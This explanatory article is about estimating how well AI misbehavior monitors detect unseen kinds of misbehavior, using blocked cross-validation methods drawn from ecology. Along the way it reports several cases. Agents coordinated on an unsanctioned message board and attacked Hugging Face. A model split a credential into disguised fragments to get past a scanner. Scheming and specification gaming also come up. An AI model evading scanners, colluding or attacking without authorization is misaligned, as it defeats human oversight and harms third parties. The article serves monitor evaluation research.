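# Splitting monitor benchmarks to estimate performance on unseen kinds of AI misbehavior

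## What a monitor's test score is meant to predict

A monitor is a system that reads what an AI system receives or does and labels it harmful or benign. Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line) use monitors to pick out the few transcripts a person should review. Before relying on a monitor, they test it on a benchmark, a collection of labeled transcripts, and get a score. The score matters only as a forecast of how the monitor will do on transcripts that nobody has labeled, because the company already has the labels for the benchmark.

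Some of those transcripts will contain behavior that no benchmark has listed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a test of hacking skills in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls it the first known case of a collective of agents attacking without authorization. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same software since May, but a benchmark compiled that spring is very unlikely to have had a category for what they did in July.

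*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not run on the evaluations involved, so none of this counts as a monitor failing its test. A benchmark score does not apply to traffic that no monitor reads, so everything below assumes that the monitor is switched on.

### What developers fit a monitor on

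Monitors come in three common forms, and the fitting data (everything developers use to build the monitor) are easier to identify in some forms than in others.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model whose developers have adjusted its weights on labeled examples so that it produces the label itself. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made one from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using 153,581 labeled samples as the fitting data. The classifier takes a task and an AI system's solution, and returns "misbehavior" or "benign".

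An activation probe never reads the text directly. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are its activations, and the probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that catch users asking Google's Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind they describe averages a weighted sum over the n tokens of the text:

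score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here x₁ is the list of activations for the first token, and w is a list of weights, one per activation. Fitting means choosing w and a constant offset so that the score, once squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is near 1 on harmful examples and near 0 on benign ones. The probe flags an example when the squeezed score passes a threshold. Kramár and colleagues set that threshold on a separate validation set by minimizing a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with false alarms weighted most heavily. The validation examples are therefore fitting data too, even though they weren't used to choose w. A probe adds little computation because the monitored model computes its activations anyway, and by Kramár and colleagues' figures it is over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models they compared it with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026)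 describes a production defense that combines probes with trained classifiers and runs the more compute-intensive classification only on content that an earlier stage has flagged.

The third form is a prompted language model, which is an off-the-shelf model with written instructions for judging a transcript. It has fitting data even though nobody changes any weights, because somebody wrote the prompt with certain examples in mind, picked the model, and decided how high a score must be to count as an alarm.

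Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, make these choices unusually easy to see. They studied monitors for scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals of its own while deceiving the people it works for. They had language models write 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of them containing scheming, using two generation methods. They then ranked 45 candidate monitors (15 prompts, each on 3 models) on the transcripts from each method and selected the best. Selecting monitors this way is a form of fitting, as adjusting weights is, and it can lead to overfitting. When they kept rewriting the winning prompts to fix errors on the synthetic transcripts, results in other environments mostly stayed flat or got worse, with one exception, a prompt that people had refined by hand. On inspection, the rewrites seemed to be fitting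 quirks of the synthetic data.

(The model underneath a prompted monitor has also read plenty about misbehavior during its original training. Outsiders can't list that text, let alone divide it, so in practice "fitting data" has to mean the examples the monitor's own developers used.)

### Miss rate, false alarm rate and AUC

Suppose a monitor goes through 1,000 labeled transcripts, with these (invented) results:

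| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor does not flag, which here is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither changes if the benchmark's author adds more benign transcripts of the same sort.

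The workload does change a lot, though. Say only 1 transcript in 10,000 is harmful in real use. Then a million transcripts contain 100 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with about 50,000 benign ones. A reviewer would open more than 600 flagged transcripts for each real case. This is why people who build monitors for rare behavior care so much about how they perform at low false alarm rates.

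Lowering the threshold reduces misses but raises false alarms. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one. Suppose three harmful transcripts score 9, 7 and 4, and four benign ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The harmful transcript scores higher in eleven of the twelve harmful–benign pairs (all but the 4 against the 6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. Storf and colleagues used a variant that counts only the region where the false alarm rate is below 20%, rescaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and guessing gets 0.1. Their selected monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on this variant in the test environments.

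AUC doesn't measure whether a monitor's threshold is well placed, which matters a lot for unfamiliar misbehavior. If a new type of sabotage always gets a suspicion score of 5 and benign transcripts get 3, the AUC is a perfect 1.0, but a monitor whose developers set the threshold at 7 using older types would miss every case.

### Random splits and blocked splits

To get any of these numbers, a developer has to keep some examples out of the fitting data. The usual method is a random split, which assigns each example to fitting or testing by chance, regardless of how similar it is to other examples. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small collection. The developer divides the examples into parts, called folds, fits the monitor on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing.

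AutoMonitor-Bench has 3,010 samples: 1,172 on violations of safety rules and permissions, 962 on sycophancy and bias (the model shifts its answer toward a hint or social pressure in the prompt), and 876 on specification gaming (the model exploits a loophole in how its task is scored). Half the samples are benign counterparts. Yang and colleagues used the whole benchmark for testing and collected their training data separately, but a developer with no other data might use it for both.

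With five random folds of 602 samples, each test fold contains about 175 samples on specification gaming, and about 700 more are in the fitting data. The fitting data also includes many examples of every other category. Blocked cross-validation instead treats each category as a block, a set of related examples that the developer keeps together on one side of the split, and leaves out one whole block at a time. This takes three rounds, and in one of them the developer fits the monitor on the 2,134 samples from the other categories and tests it on all 876 specification-gaming samples.

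A block can be a category, a source dataset, all the transcripts from one agent, or something much smaller. Each misbehaving response in AutoMonitor-Bench is paired with a benign response to the same request, and assigning responses at random to five folds would separate a pair about four times in five. A developer who keeps each pair in the same fold is using blocks of two responses.

### Three different forecasts

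Which split is right depends on what the score is supposed to forecast, and there are at least three candidates.

The easiest case to predict is a new transcript of a known type of misbehavior. For example, a company that has caught an agent tampering with unit tests in a certain coding environment may want to know how often the monitor will catch the same thing next month. A random split suits this well if the collected examples are a fair sample of next month's, which is a big assumption. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic test their internal monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. A random split of these transcripts estimates the detection rate on more synthetic attacks, which is informative about real ones only insofar as the two are similar.

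A monitor may also face a known type of misbehavior in a new setting. Estimating its performance there requires test examples from settings that are absent from the fitting data. Kramár and colleagues deliberately trained probes on short prompts and tested them on data that included cyberattack requests inside very long inputs, a format absent from both the training and validation data. Existing probe designs performed poorly on these inputs, which a random split of the short prompts could not have revealed.

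The scheming monitors of Storf and colleagues belong here as well, although their test looks more demanding at first sight. They tested on 7,500 transcripts from five environments that had played no part in choosing the prompts. But they also checked by hand that every hidden task in those environments fit the same definition of scheming from which they had generated the synthetic data. So 0.853 and 0.866 are forecasts for misbehavior of a familiar description in unfamiliar surroundings. (For what it's worth, the surroundings may not have mattered much in this case. A monitor that they fitted on 1,000 separate transcripts from the test environments scored 0.81, which is no better, though they put only limited effort into optimizing it.)

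It is hardest to predict how a monitor will perform on a type of misbehavior its developers have never seen. To estimate this, they have to leave one whole type out of the fitting data, including the examples used to write the prompt and set the threshold, and then test the monitor on that type. The omitted type is still only a stand-in for an unseen one, because someone knew enough about it to put it in the benchmark.

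New types of misbehavior keep appearing in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that was blocked by a scanner for access credentials. The model split a credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled it at run time. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of failure, and the company concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) likewise argues that some failures appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use.

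It's easy to confuse a forecast about known kinds of misbehavior with one about new kinds. After the July incident, OpenAI stated that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI had revised and expanded the monitoring with the incident in view, so by then the behavior was a known type. OpenAI's replay test of the long-running model, in which new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, also covered known behavior, because OpenAI ran it in environments where the model had already misbehaved. Both are sensible checks that a repair works, but neither is much of a guide to how well the monitoring will catch new kinds of misbehavior.

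### The same problem on a map

Ecologists face a similar problem. Suppose they want to map how much living matter a rainforest holds above ground. They measure it on a limited number of plots, many only a few kilometers apart because they follow the roads. They fit a model that predicts these measurements from climate, satellite and other data available for the whole forest, and use it to fill in the rest of the map.

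Plots a few kilometers apart tend to share soil, rainfall and history, so they tend to hold similar amounts of forest. This similarity between nearby places is called spatial autocorrelation. It fades with distance, and beyond the autocorrelation range, two plots are no more alike than any random pair. If the foresters choose their test plots at random, nearly every test plot has a close neighbor in the fitting data, but most of the unmapped forest does not. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, describe the common remedy, spatial block cross-validation, which cuts the map into blocks and tests on one whole block at a time. They also describe a long-running dispute about whether this overcorrects, since a test block can easily lie farther from the plots used for fitting than most of the land the map has to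 cover.

The correspondence with a monitor benchmark goes like this:

| Map | Monitor benchmark |
| --- | --- |
| Site | Transcript |
| Region | Misbehavior type |
| Sampled plots | Collected examples |
| Unmapped land | Future behavior |

This analogy has limits, among other reasons because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between sabotage and sycophancy. Still, each of the three forecasts corresponds to a situation in mapping. A new transcript of a known type is like a spot between two plots, where the model can interpolate. A type never seen is like a region with no plots, where the model has to extrapolate, that is, predict for cases unlike any in the fitting data. A known type in a new setting falls in between, like a wide gap inside a region that foresters have otherwise sampled well. Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal in mapping, and that interpolation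 and extrapolation are the two ends of a continuum.

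## Theory: why related training and test examples inflate a score

Suppose reviewers rate how serious each misbehaving transcript is, and a monitor has to predict the rating. (Most real monitors answer yes or no, but ratings make the algebra easier.) Some types of misbehavior are worse than others on average, and transcripts of the same type also differ among themselves. The simplest model of this has two levels:

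rating = overall mean + type effect + individual noise

All transcripts of a type share the same type effect, which has variance A across types. Each transcript has its own noise term, with variance E. The benchmark contains K types, with m examples of each used for fitting, and all the type effects and noise terms are independent.

### Known types and new types

To predict the rating of a new transcript of a known type, the developer can use the average of that type's m fitting examples. The average and the new rating contain the same type effect, so it cancels. That leaves the new transcript's own noise, with variance E, and the noise remaining in the average, with variance E/m:

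expected squared error on a known type = E(1 + 1/m)

A new type has no average yet, so the developer falls back on the grand mean of all Km ratings. Nothing cancels the new type's effect now, and it contributes A. The K type effects inside the grand mean contribute another A/K, and the noise contributes E + E/(Km):

expected squared error on a new type = A(1 + 1/K) + E(1 + 1/(Km))

With A = E = 1, 10 types and 20 examples of each, the error is 1.05 on a known type and 2.105 on a new one. A random split gives a score very close to 1.05, because nearly every test transcript has many other examples of its type in the fitting data. A developer who uses that score to predict error on new types will therefore expect about half the error they will get. Leaving out one whole type at a time gives 2.117, which is slightly too high because each round fits on nine types instead of ten.

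Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't help much:

| Types (K) | Examples per type (m) | Error, known type | Error, new type | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 1.050 | 2.105 | 1.055 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 2.100 | 1.099 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.050 | 2.011 | 0.961 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.050 | 2.001 | 0.951 |

The gap widens slightly with fifty times as many examples per type, because the extra examples mostly improve predictions for known types. It shrinks by only a tenth with a hundred times as many types, because the extra types make the estimate of the grand mean very accurate but don't reduce the uncertainty about the new type's own effect.

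The model can overstate the error on new types because a real monitor reads the transcript, and the text may reveal part of the type effect. A is then only the part the monitor can't infer from the text, and seeing more types might help it infer more. The model can also understate the error, because a real monitor isn't told when a transcript belongs to a new type. If the monitor mistakes the transcript for a random known type and predicts that type's average, the expected error is 2A + E(1 + 1/m), or 3.05.

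### Learning the group instead of the behavior

So far the developer has told the monitor which type each transcript belongs to. A flexible model can often infer the type from an input unrelated to the outcome. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) call this overfitting to structure in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. One of their examples is a lizard that spread through an archipelago from a single island, so that neighboring islands have similar populations for purely historical reasons. Neighboring islands also have similar climates. A model that predicts the lizard populations from climate will therefore seem to work even if climate doesn't affect the lizard, because the model can use climate to infer roughly where each island is.

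The equivalent for a monitor might be a benchmark in which all the sabotage transcripts come from one coding environment, whose logs contain a distinctive file path. The path is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only inside the benchmark. A random split puts transcripts with this path in both the training and test sets, so recognizing it raises the monitor's score. Experiments on detectors of malicious prompts have measured real shortcuts.

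This inflation is hard to notice because the usual check for dependence looks at the model's residuals, its errors after fitting, and these can look independent even when the score is badly inflated. In the two-level model, a monitor that predicts the grand mean for everything leaves the type effects in its errors, so the errors on two transcripts of the same type have a correlation of about 0.47. But its score is only mildly inflated, with an error of 1.91 when the developer leaves out one transcript at a time and 2.105 on new types. A monitor that has learned to recognize the ten types subtracts each type's average, and the correlation falls to about −0.05, which looks like independence. Its leave-one-out error is 1.05, but its error on new types is still 2.105 if it predicts the grand mean for them.

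Roberts and colleagues saw signs of this in a model of where Douglas fir grows in western North America. The model's residuals showed practically no autocorrelation beyond about 220 km, yet its accuracy on held-out areas kept falling as the distance to the fitting data grew far beyond that. They thought unfamiliar climates were unlikely to explain the decline, since splitting the data by climate alone had only a moderate effect. Their preferred explanation was that the model had overfitted regional structure that changes over long distances, which hid that structure from the residual check. The case study doesn't prove this, but the algebra above shows that it can happen.

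### Moran's I and the variogram

Moran's I is a single number for how strongly errors cluster. For N transcripts with errors r₁, r₂, … and mean error r̄,

I = (N / W) × Σ wᵢⱼ (rᵢ − r̄)(rⱼ − r̄) / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if transcripts i and j count as neighbors and 0 otherwise. W is the sum of all the weights, and the sum in the numerator runs over all ordered pairs. For example, in a row of four transcripts where each is a neighbor of the next, a monitor that gets the first two wrong and the last two right (errors 1, 1, 0, 0) has I = 1/3. A monitor whose errors alternate (1, 0, 1, 0) has I = −1. If the errors are independent, the expected value of I is −1/(N − 1), which is close to zero for any benchmark of reasonable size.

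Transcripts have no location on a map, but a developer can find each one's neighbors by computing its embedding, a list of numbers from a language model that tends to be similar for similar texts. The developer would record the monitor's error on each test transcript (the transcript's label, 1 or 0, minus the monitor's score, between 0 and 1), link each transcript to its k nearest neighbors in the embedding space, and compute I. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the developer would shuffle the errors among the transcripts many times and count how often the shuffled data give an I at least as large.

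Other fields already do this with abstract distances. *ndscape* (2026) maps different ways of breaking a many-class decision into a tree of two-way choices, and uses Moran's I with 50 neighbors and 999 shuffles to test whether trees close together on the map perform alike. A tutorial from the Pachter Lab tries "spatial" statistics on blood cells with no recorded positions, linking cells with similar gene activity instead. Scanpy, a software package for that kind of biology, has a function that computes Moran's I on a graph supplied by the user.

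The variogram shows how far the dependence reaches. The developer sorts all pairs of transcripts by embedding distance, groups them into bins, and plots for each bin

γ(d) = ½ × average of (rᵢ − rⱼ)² over pairs about distance d apart

If nearby errors are alike, the curve starts low, rises and then levels off at a distance called the autocorrelation range. For the raw ratings in the two-level model, γ is E = 1 for pairs of the same type and A + E = 2 for pairs of different types, so the curve would step from 1 to 2 if the embedding separated the types well. After the monitor has subtracted the type averages, the curve is flat at about 1 and the dependence is no longer visible.

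For this reason Roberts and colleagues advise measuring dependence on the raw data. This is awkward for monitors because the benchmark's designers chose the labels. If they paired every harmful transcript with a benign one, a variogram of the labels will mostly show the pairing. It is probably better to measure dependence on the errors from a run that leaves out whole types. In the two-level model, two such errors from the same type have a correlation of 0.53, because neither prediction could account for the type effect.

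Moran's I has weaknesses of its own. *A Kernel Independence Test for Geographical Language Variation* (2016), which examines its use on regional word choice, points out that it can miss strong dependence when the pattern is more complex than nearby things being alike, and that a global figure can miss dependence in a few hot spots. A monitor that fails on one small type of misbehavior and does well on everything else would produce such a hot spot. A model can also be trained to lower the statistic directly. *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adds Moran's I to the quantity that a model minimizes in training, to spread its errors more evenly over a city. That may be a good goal, but a low value afterwards would be weak evidence of how the model does elsewhere. The statistic also depends heavily on the choice of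 embedding. Two acts of sabotage, one in Python code and one in a spreadsheet, may lie far apart because embeddings pick up topic and format as well as mechanism.

### When ordinary cross-validation is sound

None of this means that related examples always spoil a random split. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, start from essentially the two-level model above and prove a general condition. Ordinary cross-validation gives the right error on average if each held-out example relates to the rest of the data as a future case will relate to the fitting data. In symbols,

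P(yₖ | xₖ, T₋ₖ) = P(y_new | x_new, T₋ₖ)

Here yₖ and xₖ are the outcome and inputs of a held-out example, T₋ₖ is the data without that example, and y_new and x_new are the outcome and inputs of a future case. The left side describes the information the remaining data provide about the held-out outcome, and the right side describes the information they provide about a future one. The score is too good when the remaining data provide more information about the held-out outcome. The condition doesn't involve the algorithm, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a fitted straight line.

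In the two-level model, the condition holds for future transcripts of known types but not of new ones. Schratz, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *mlr3spatiotempcv*, give a similar example in which a developer trains a model to recognize crops in satellite images, using 2,000 grid cells from 100 fields. Testing on random cells would measure how well the model identifies the crop in a field it has already seen. The developer doesn't need this, because each field has one crop and its label is already known. The model's purpose is to label new fields, so the developer should hold out whole fields. If the model is meant for a neighboring region, the developer should hold out whole sub-regions instead.

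Rabinowicz and Rosset complain that Roberts and colleagues, among others, wrongly treat cross-validation as unsuitable whenever data are correlated. The criticism fits the summary of the earlier paper, where Roberts and colleagues recommend blocking wherever a dataset has dependence structure. But in the body of the paper they accept that random splits may give fair estimates for predictions within the same places, periods and groups. They also recommend blocking to find out which inputs are causal, which a theorem about average error doesn't address.

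A test set drawn at random from the target traffic meets the condition by construction, but nobody can sample misbehavior that hasn't happened yet.

### Correcting the score instead of the split

When the condition fails, Rabinowicz and Rosset keep the random split and add a correction to its squared error:

correction = (2/n) × [tr(H · Cov(y, y)) − n · h · Cov(y_fit, y_new)]

Row k of the matrix H holds the weights that the model gives the other outcomes when it predicts outcome k. The trace (tr) multiplies each weight by the covariance between the outcome being predicted and the outcome being weighted, then sums the products over all n held-out examples. The second term is the same calculation for a future case, with weights h. The correction is therefore twice the amount by which predictions covary, on average, more with held-out outcomes than with future ones.

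The grand-mean monitor is a good check on the correction. When the developer leaves out one of the 200 transcripts, the monitor predicts the average of the other 199 ratings, each with weight 1/199. Nineteen of these ratings are for transcripts of the same type as the held-out one and have covariance A = 1 with its rating. The rest have covariance zero. A new type has no covariance with any of them, so the second term is zero and the correction is 2 × 19/199 = 0.191. Adding this to the cross-validation error of 1.914 gives 2.105, the correct error for a new type.

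The formula also applies when future cases come from a known group but a new subgroup, such as a known type of misbehavior in a new setting. The correction then includes only the covariance that future cases will not share.

In one of Rabinowicz and Rosset's simulations, with 400 observations in eight groups, the true error was 60.00 and the corrected estimate averaged 60.1, whether they supplied the variances or estimated them. The estimate had a standard deviation of 12 or 13 across simulated datasets, so any single estimate could be well off. They also fitted three models to the purchases of 100 random shoppers and tested them on 900 others. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, the corrected version chose the right model, which used only the product category and no information about the shopper, such as age or gender.

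To use the correction, a developer must know or estimate the covariances among the outcomes, and between those outcomes and future cases. The model must also be linear, meaning that each prediction is a weighted sum of the fitting outcomes, with weights that don't depend on those outcomes. That includes least squares and Gaussian process regression but excludes almost every monitor. Even for linear models, other standard formulas can fail when samples are correlated. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that generalized cross-validation, a popular shortcut for leaving out one example at a time, then gives the wrong error for ridge regression. The paper also derives a corrected version for the case in which the noise has the same correlations as the data.

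*Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) proves that the condition for soundness holds for any measure of error, and extends the correction to yes/no classifiers, including neural networks. For a monitor, the correction depends on w, the extra covariance between flags and labels that is present in cross-validation but will be absent in future use. The corrected false alarm rate is the measured rate plus w × n/n₀, and the corrected detection rate is the measured rate minus w × n/n₁, where n is the total number of cases, n₀ the number of benign ones and n₁ the number of harmful ones. In the earlier example with 900 benign and 100 harmful transcripts, a w of 0.01 would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 6.1% and the miss rate from 20% to 30%. The miss rate rises nine times as much because there are nine times as many benign cases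 as harmful ones. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives a corrected AUC.

Estimating w requires a full statistical model of how labels arise, including the group effects. The developer simulates new labels from this model many times, refits the classifier each time, and measures the covariance. Yuval and Rosset offer approximations for neural networks that need less computation, such as refitting only the last layer, and expect them to understate the optimism somewhat. They tested last-layer refitting on a network that detects smiles in photographs, which was fitted on about 2,000 pictures of 100 celebrities and tested on 900 other celebrities. The approximation captured most of the optimism. It is hard to see how the procedure would work for a prompted monitor, since somebody would have to rewrite the prompt for every set of simulated labels.

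Both corrections also assume that each future case, taken on its own, comes from the same distribution as the benchmark. For monitors, this means that new types of misbehavior are drawn from the same population as the old ones, with the same variance A. A benchmark with a handful of types can estimate A only very roughly. The assumption is plausible for new faces and new shoppers, but it may fail for new misbehavior, which can come from more capable models or from models that developers trained to avoid the old types. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave predictions outside the sampled range to further research, and Yuval and Rosset do the same for shifts in the inputs.

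## Simulations in which the true error is known

A model nearly always scores worse when a researcher holds out whole blocks than when the split is random, but the worse score isn't necessarily more accurate. If the estimated error is 10 with a random split and 15 with a blocked split, the true error could be 9, 12 or 20. Field data can't show which estimate is closer, because nobody has measured the rest of the forest. Roberts and colleagues noted in 2017 that few studies had explicitly shown blocked estimates to be closer to the truth.

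A simulation avoids this problem. The researcher generates an outcome for every site, fits a model on some of the sites, and compares each estimate of the error with the model's actual error on the rest. The researcher also has to decide which sites count as "the rest", and much of the disagreement among ecologists is about that decision.

### A hundred artificial landscapes

Roberts and colleagues generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each cell had values for four environmental variables, which were similar in neighboring cells, and a species abundance that depended on those variables in complicated ways. For each landscape they fitted a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They then estimated its error using random folds, square or rectangular blocks of several sizes, and buffers. For the buffers, they tested on one cell at a time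 and excluded every cell within a fixed radius of it from the fitting data.

To get the true error, they applied the model fitted to each landscape to the other 99 and averaged the results. The other landscapes had the same ecological rules but their own random arrangements of environments, so none of their cells neighbored a cell used for fitting.

By this standard, random folds gave error estimates that were much too low. Blocks and buffers gave much closer estimates, especially when the researchers left out test cells whose environment had no counterpart in the fitting data. The model's errors were autocorrelated up to a distance of about 10 cells. Blocks had to be substantially larger than that to give a good estimate, but a buffer with a radius equal to that distance was enough.

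Most of the difference is probably due to how far the test cells are from the fitting data. If fitting cells surround a 10 by 10 block, 36 of its 100 cells directly border the fitting data and none is more than five cells away from it. Even at the center of a 20 by 20 block, a cell is only ten cells from the nearest fitting cell. With a buffer, every test cell is at least the chosen distance from all the fitting data.

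Misbehavior can also fall on the boundary between two categories. An agent that rewrites a unit test so that its own broken code passes could be labeled as specification gaming or as sabotage. If a developer holds out all the transcripts labeled as sabotage, near-copies of some of them may remain in the fitting data, labeled as specification gaming. The equivalent of a buffer would be to remove every fitting example that closely resembles a test transcript, whatever its category.

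### Choosing the wrong model

Developers also use test scores to choose between models, and a biased score can lead them to the wrong one. Roberts and colleagues tested this with 50 imaginary species on a simulated family tree. Each species' body mass was a three-parameter quadratic function of latitude, plus an error that was similar in closely related species. The researchers compared eight candidate curves of increasing complexity and repeated the exercise 100 times.

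Random folds picked the correct curve in only 12 to 18% of runs, and more often chose one that was too complex. Leaving out one species at a time did no better, and neither did ordinary regression with AIC, a standard criterion that penalizes complexity. Generalized least squares, a form of regression that accounts for how the species are related, picked the correct curve in 60% of runs. Folds made of whole branches of the evolutionary tree and buffers that excluded close relatives also did well.

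The 60% probably makes generalized least squares look better than it is, since the simulated errors had exactly the structure it assumes. Even so, its estimates of its own error were too low. Blocking could also overestimate the true error. The simulated errors were correlated up to about 0.5 units of distance on the tree, and blocking's estimates were too high when the buffer was 1.0 units or when there were only five large blocks.

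*Data leakage jeopardizes ecological applications of machine learning* (Stock, Gregr and Chan, 2023) reports tests on 2,000 artificial datasets that imitate those used to estimate marine life from satellite images. Simple linear models had the lowest true error on most of the datasets. Cross-validation with ten random folds underestimated the error of every kind of model, but it did so by such a large amount for random forests that they appeared to be the best choice. Spatial blocks reduced the underestimate without removing it, and the remaining underestimate was largest for the machine-learning models. The blocks in this test were therefore still too lenient, whereas critics of blocking usually complain that it is too harsh.

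A company choosing between a simple activation probe and a fine-tuned classifier faces a similar comparison. The classifier has more capacity to learn incidental features shared by transcripts of one type, so a random split may inflate its score more than the probe's. The company could then choose the classifier even though it does worse on new types, and the scores from the random split would not reveal the mistake.

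### Blocking in predictor space

A test site can be close to a fitting site on the map but unlike it in the ways that matter to the prediction. This difference is measured by distance in predictor space, the space whose axes are the model's inputs. If a model predicts from climate, two sites are close in this space when their climates are similar, wherever they are.

Roberts and colleagues compared distance on the ground with distance in climate, using their Douglas fir records. These are real observations, so the true error is unknown and the comparison shows only how the score responds to the split. They split the records using checkerboards with squares of various sizes, clusters with similar climates, and buffers of 100 to 1,500 km. For each split, they measured both distances between the test sites and the fitting data.

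Splitting by climate lowered the score much less than large spatial blocks did, partly because sites in different climate clusters can be close together. A cold site on a ridge and a warm one in the valley below belong to different clusters but share a history, local competitors and diseases. These shared influences can remain in both the fitting and the test data, and Roberts and colleagues warn that the score may then still be too high. Large spatial blocks have the opposite problem, because they can remove a whole climate from the fitting data along with the neighboring sites, so the model has to extrapolate. Buffers minimized this unwanted extrapolation, and the model scored higher with them than with the other methods at similar geographic distances.

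For a monitor, the nearest equivalent of a climate cluster is a group of transcripts with similar embeddings. Holding out such groups tests the monitor on unfamiliar content. But transcripts from the same agent or coding environment may end up on both sides of the split, and the monitor can still benefit from recognizing that agent or environment.

Roberts and colleagues also point out a problem with averaging over folds when the aim is to imitate a particular kind of extrapolation. Each block serves as the test set once, and the more closely one block resembles the future cases of interest, the less the others do, so the score on the most relevant fold may be more informative than the average. For instance, a company mainly worried about agents acting together would learn more from the fold that tests on coordinated behavior than from an average that includes the sycophancy fold.

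### The Amazon experiment

The case against blocking is based on a simulation that defines the truth differently. In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) took an existing map of above-ground biomass for a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle of the Amazon basin and treated it as correct. The map didn't need to match the real forest, as long as its values had spatial structure. This gave them a known biomass for each of about 1.5 million one-square-kilometer cells.

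They then pretended to know only 500 cells, fitted a random forest to these using 28 predictors (climate, relief, soil and satellite measurements), and predicted the rest of the map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells: on a regular grid, completely at random, and in clusters. The true error was the model's error over the whole rectangle. They compared it with four estimates:

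- ordinary cross-validation with random folds
- cross-validation with spatial blocks
- leaving out one cell at a time with a buffer of 350 km
- a fresh random sample of 500 cells, used only for testing

Random folds gave nearly unbiased estimates of the error when the cells were gridded or randomly scattered. When the cells were clustered, random folds underestimated the error, as they would for the foresters' roadside plots. Both spatial methods overestimated it in all three designs, the buffer severely. The fresh random sample gave unbiased estimates in all three, and they varied little.

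The buffer did poorly because it tested the model on a much harder task than filling in the map. With 500 cells scattered at random over this rectangle, the average spot on the map is about 28 km from the nearest cell. The buffer tested the model only on cells at least 350 km from any fitting data, and around a central test cell it also removed about a quarter of the fitting data.

The radius was a fair choice, though. Wadoux and colleagues set it slightly above the autocorrelation range of the biomass values, and Roberts and colleagues had recommended blocks at least as large as the range in the raw data. Roberts and colleagues had also argued that a slightly conservative score does little harm compared with unwarranted confidence. But the Amazon experiment suggests that the score can be much more conservative than that. Such a score could lead to a useful monitor being rejected, or to reviewers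 spending time on a weakness that rarely matters.

Wadoux and colleagues conclude that spatial cross-validation has no theoretical basis and that nobody should use it to assess a map. They see its two aims as irreconcilable, because keeping test sites far enough away to be independent of the fitting data usually forces the model to extrapolate, which researchers also want to avoid.

A year later, all four joined a follow-up that partly softens this. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, used maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the known truth. They drew about 5,000 sites at a time in five patterns, from evenly spread to strongly clustered with large gaps, and repeated each pattern 100 times. For the two unclustered patterns, the blocked estimates were too pessimistic in every sample, while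 the estimates from random folds were nearly always within 10% of the true value.

The pattern with gaps reversed the ranking. De Bruin and colleagues copied it from the layout of real forest data in central Africa, and it left most of the study area without any sites. Random folds gave error estimates that were far too low. So did the alternatives the researchers had designed for clustered data, such as giving more weight to errors in thinly sampled areas, because weighting can't supply information about an area with no sites. Blocks came closest to the true error, though their estimate for biomass was still slightly too low. De Bruin and colleagues caution that blocks work here only if the missing areas are about as hard to predict as the held-out blocks. They would rather collect more data or leave the empty areas off the map.

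A monitor benchmark is more like the pattern with gaps than like a regular grid. Developers collect many transcripts of the few types of misbehavior they know how to elicit, and none of the types they haven't thought of.

### Why a probability sample needs no blocks

Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead. The researcher draws test sites at random from the whole area of interest, so that every site has a non-zero chance of selection and the researcher knows that chance for each site drawn. The chances don't have to be equal, since a site with half the usual chance can count double in the average.

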